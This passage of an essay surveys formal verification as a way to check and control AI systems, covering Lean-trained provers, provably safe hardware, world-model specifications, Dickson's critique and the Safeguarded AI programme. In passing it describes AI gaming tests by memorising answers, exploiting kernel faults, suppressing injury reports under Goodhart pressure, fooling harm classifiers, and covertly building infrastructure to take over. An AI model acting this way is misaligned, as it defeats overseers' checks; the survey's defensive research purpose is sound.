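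His first piece of evidence is the common belief that P does not equal NP. Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, objects that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief supports only a much weaker claim, that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but a method for checking whether any given program stops would have to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

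One reader commented on Wentworth's post that a customer doesn't have to judge every program, and can send back an unclear one and ask for another. Another replied that this fails if the supplier is looking for programs that only seem clear. They also discussed how much it helps that people can usually confirm a flaw once someone points it out. A second AI could point out flaws, but if it reported no more, that would not prove that none remained.

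In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that his main disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, is over whether checking solutions is generally easy. If it is, people can delegate almost anything.

### What a proof adds

Another reader of Wentworth's post gives a simpler example of something that is easy to make and hard to check. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the product cannot practically tell that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also supplies the two primes, a computer can quickly confirm that both are prime and that their product matches.

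A formal proof does the same for a program. A kernel can check the proof without running the program, which answers the question Leike left open. A proof can also establish that a program has no flaws of a given kind, whereas a second AI could only report the flaws it had found.

The producer has to find a proof, and sometimes none exists. Suppose a formal system had a correct proof for every program that runs forever. One could then find out whether any program halts by running it while searching through all possible proofs, because eventually either the program would stop or the search would find a proof that it never does. But that would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so some programs must run forever although the system cannot prove it. A judge who insists on proofs will therefore reject some good programs. This makes the rule less useful without making it less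 safe, and programmers can usually avoid the problem by writing programs with proof in mind.

Someone also has to state the property to be proved. Leike's example of a safe and useful AI is a theorem prover that receives a formal statement and returns a proof or a counterexample for a checker to test. It would help with the parts of alignment research that people can state as theorems, but it could not judge, for example, whether a research plan is good.

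### AlphaProof: a proof checker as a trainer

A proof checker can train an AI as well as judge it. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof, the prover that later tested the statements in Formal Conjectures, learned from Lean:

1. A language model translated about a million mathematical problems into Lean, often in several versions.
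2. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each formal statement.
3. Whenever Lean accepted one, the training program adjusted AlphaProof to make similar steps more likely in future.
4. With practice, AlphaProof could solve harder problems, which gave it further proofs to learn from.

AlphaProof was trained on 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. However, they took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have nine hours for all six. AI systems have since become much better at mathematics.

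Lean could grade attempts at 80 million problems, which no person could have done, even though it cannot solve any of them itself. Checking a proof here therefore takes less work than finding one, and the checker can be less capable than the solver. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that such tasks have become especially important now that training by reward works well in general.

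An AI that translates so many problems will mistranslate some, but this does little harm in training. A prover can still learn from the Goldbach statement with minus signs, for example, because a sound kernel accepts only valid proofs. If a mistranslated statement is false, AlphaProof can learn from disproving it. Bad translations may still waste time or make the practice too easy.

Google DeepMind had people translate the olympiad problems into formal language by hand, because a correct proof of the wrong problem would have been worthless. Anyone who wants to rely on a theorem likewise needs a proof of the right statement.

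David Dalrymple, the founding director of the British research programme Safeguarded AI, describes another advantage of training with a kernel in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He says that an AI would find a kernel much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. A program meant to sort lists could pass ten tests by storing the ten answers, but nobody could prove that it sorts every list. This advantage disappears if the AI may choose its own theorem. The training also rewards an AI for finding faults in the kernel.

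### Machines that refuse to act without a proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose making proofs a condition for using dangerous technology. They extend proof-carrying code to hardware. A graphics processor would not run a program without a proof that the program complies with agreed rules, and a drone would not fly without one.

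One proposal uses the example of terrorists who want to release an engineered virus. The AI that designs molecules and the machine that makes DNA would each require a proof that the design is harmless. The drones meant to spread the virus would not take off. AI could write the programs and the proofs, but not the program that checks the proofs, and people would keep control of the specifications.

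Tegmark and Omohundro call demanding proofs of safety the only path to controllable AI. They argue that a computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile superintelligence may find it. This is right in principle for a single computer, since checking every state would prove any true safety property. But a memory of just 1,000 bits has more than 10³⁰⁰ states, too many to check. A system may therefore well be safe even if nobody can find a proof, so a missing proof is a reason for caution but doesn't show that a flaw exists.

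They expect that most of the programs people end up using will not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. A network would learn how to do a task, and other tools would extract its method as ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated method turned what it had learned into a Python program, and the verification language Dafny then proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly.

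In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Addition is an unusually favorable case because its rule is short and exact. Nobody has a comparable rule for recognizing a pedestrian, so it is unclear what specification the extracted program would have to satisfy.

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hard steps were writing the code and proving it correct. AI has since made both much easier, as the recent proofs about Signal and the open-source libraries show. It has helped less with writing the specification, which they wanted to leave to people.

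### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider family of proposals that includes Tegmark and Omohundro's. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as its outputs pass a check before they take effect. The check requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of what those outputs would do, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then establishes that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or that it fails with at most some small probability.

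Suppose an AI drives a warehouse cart, and the specification is that the cart never hits the wall. According to the world model, the cart moves at v = 2 meters per second, the brakes start to work within t = 0.1 seconds, and they then reduce the speed by at least b = 4 meters per second every second. A simple safety program overrides the AI and brakes when the distance to the wall falls to

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 \text{ meters}.$$

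To prove that this is enough, let d be the distance to the wall at any moment, let v now be the speed at that moment, and consider

$$B = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

When the brakes start to work, the cart has used up at most 0.2 meters, so B is at least zero. From then on, d shrinks at the rate v. Since the speed falls at a rate of at least b, the term v²/2b shrinks at least as fast as d. B therefore never decreases, so d never becomes negative and the cart stops in time.

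Finding a certificate like B can be difficult, but checking one only involves a few inequalities. *Safeguarded AI* is Ammann's May 2026 plan for the programme she took over from Dalrymple. She wants AI to find such certificates for systems as complicated as a power grid, and small trusted programs to check them.

For the verifier, then, checking can be easy in all three senses. But Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees where no proof is available, such as a risk estimate that would become exact if the computer ran forever. A judge who has to stop the computer after a week may not know how far off the estimate is, so this kind of checking is less reliable than a kernel.

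The kernel can't check whether the world model is accurate. If someone spills water on the warehouse floor and the brakes slow the cart by only 2 meters per second every second, the cart needs 1.2 meters to stop and hits the wall, even though the proof is still valid. An engineer can easily test the brakes without being as capable as the AI that drives the cart. Judging a model of the economy or the human body takes far more work and knowledge, and the conclusion can be no more reliable than the science behind it.

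Even a tiny error in the model can add up. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the system stays safe with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With an error probability of one in a million per step and one step per second, the formula guarantees safety with a probability of about 92 percent after a day and practically zero after a year. The system may still be perfectly safe, but the proof no longer assures it. This is a good reason to approve an AI for a limited time and then verify it again, as they suggest.

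People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior can be both accurate and readable, and suggest that the model instead allow for everything a person might do within some range. The cart would then have to be safe even if a worker suddenly ran toward it. Such a model is easier to trust, but the cart might never be allowed to move in a crowded warehouse.

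They also reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. This helps because engineers can then monitor the assumptions and switch to a backup system when one fails. The cart, for instance, could measure how well its brakes work and slow down on a wet floor. But people may still be unable to judge the assumptions well, especially if an AI wrote a model too large for anyone to read.

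### Specifying harm

The cart's specification mentions only the wall, so a cart that runs over a worker would still satisfy it. A requirement that the AI never harm anyone would need a formal definition of "harm", which Dalrymple and colleagues call a vague predicate because people disagree about borderline cases. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what happens next, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. It could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but nobody can yet read an AI's beliefs reliably.

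Instead of specifying harm directly, designers can specify something easier to measure, such as the number of reported injuries. That number may ordinarily be a good guide to how many injuries occur, but an AI that has to keep it low could do so by making injuries harder to report. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The better an AI is at planning, the more accurate the specification has to be.

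Another option, which Ammann mentions, is a specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Whoever writes the specification must define "nothing". For a car on a motorway, switching off the controls is itself dangerous. A medical AI that withholds a life-saving drug would cause no harm by this standard, though many people would say it did.

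A neural network could also learn from examples what people consider harmful, and the specification could refer to its classifications. The proof would then show only that the network never classifies the AI's actions as harmful. If the AI searches through many plans, it may find one that the network wrongly classifies as harmless, much as repeated attempts at translation eventually got past the automatic judge of Lean statements.

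The capability reading can hold for a narrow specification. For example, a warehouse worker can judge whether "the cart never touches a person" is the right rule without knowing how the cart works. For harm in general, it is hard even to define a reliable judge, because people disagree about the right answers. Part of the disagreement is political, because someone has to decide which risks are acceptable and for whom. Dalrymple and colleagues want societies to settle this by collective deliberation, and they see it as an advantage that outsiders could read and dispute a written specification.

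### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson makes the most detailed criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Like Fetzer, he argues that a proof can't guarantee how a physical system will behave, and he adds that no engineered system has ever had such a guarantee. Engineers verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for roughly 20 percent of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

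He doubts that anyone will soon be able to model the most worrying threats. Predicting precisely what a new virus would do to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading research team simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, most of them much more complicated. Researchers would also need data about the body's initial state, and a map of about a millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes.

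One reader objected that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the actual one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and such a machine would not need to simulate a body. It could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof about that comparison is quite feasible. But the list would not stop a new virus, which is what people fear an AI might design. The paper also proposes keeping the risk of any harmful use of a sequence below a fixed bound, and Dickson's objection fully applies to that proposal.

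Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. It might contain a defective part or a secret back door. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has even less evidence, because the company could send a valid proof about a different system. He concludes that such proofs would be of little use without continual inspections. Ammann lists matching the proof to the machine among the programme's open problems and hopes that methods from cryptography and supply-chain security will help.

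In the discussion below Dickson's post, Omohundro replied that nobody needs to verify systems as they are today, because engineers can design new ones so that proofs are possible. He added that physicists have a complete theory of everyday matter, and that engineers already have formal models based on it. Other participants answered that engineers fit most of their models to observations of the materials they use, rather than deriving them from fundamental physics. For example, an engineer gets the figure of 4 meters per second every second for the cart's brakes by testing them on a floor.

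Another participant in the discussion drew a distinction that explains much of the disagreement. Proving that a program is safe from attack is feasible because the statement concerns only that program. Proving that the program poses no threat to anything else is much harder, because the formal statement would have to describe every system the program could affect. For example, a series of harmless-looking requests from the program might trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the other side of the world.

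Omohundro answered that he mainly wants proofs that infrastructure is safe from attacks by AI, which are the feasible kind. He hopes to extend this approach to the hardware that AI runs on, to limit how much computing power an AI can use. One participant called this useful but incomplete, since an AI trying to take over could build its own infrastructure out of sight.

A theoretical objection seems less serious. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young reports a proof that the problem of an AI verifying its own meaning is NP-complete even in simplified forms. But a proposed solution to any problem in NP is easy to check, so the result does not hinder a judge who leaves the search for a solution to someone else.

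### What Safeguarded AI had delivered by late 2026

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, which the British government's research agency ARIA is backing with £59 million. According to Ammann, the original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in areas such as balancing an energy grid. The demonstration was meant to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

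By May 2026, she considered a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. AI had also advanced faster than expected. The programme had set aside £18 million to train specialized AI systems, but Dalrymple told ARIA in November 2025 that ordinary AI models would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. The money went instead to open-source tools for writing and checking formal models.

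The programme has also shifted from physical systems toward cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's page as of December 2026, reports that the agency canceled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first round continues. The agency is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. In one of the earlier projects, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. The page describes funded work and plans, but no AI that runs a power grid or a supply chain under a proven guarantee.

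The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann expects that as AI gets better at finding proofs, people will increasingly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions behind them. Part of the programme's funding therefore goes to tools that help people read a specification, for example by showing them unexpected cases it would allow.
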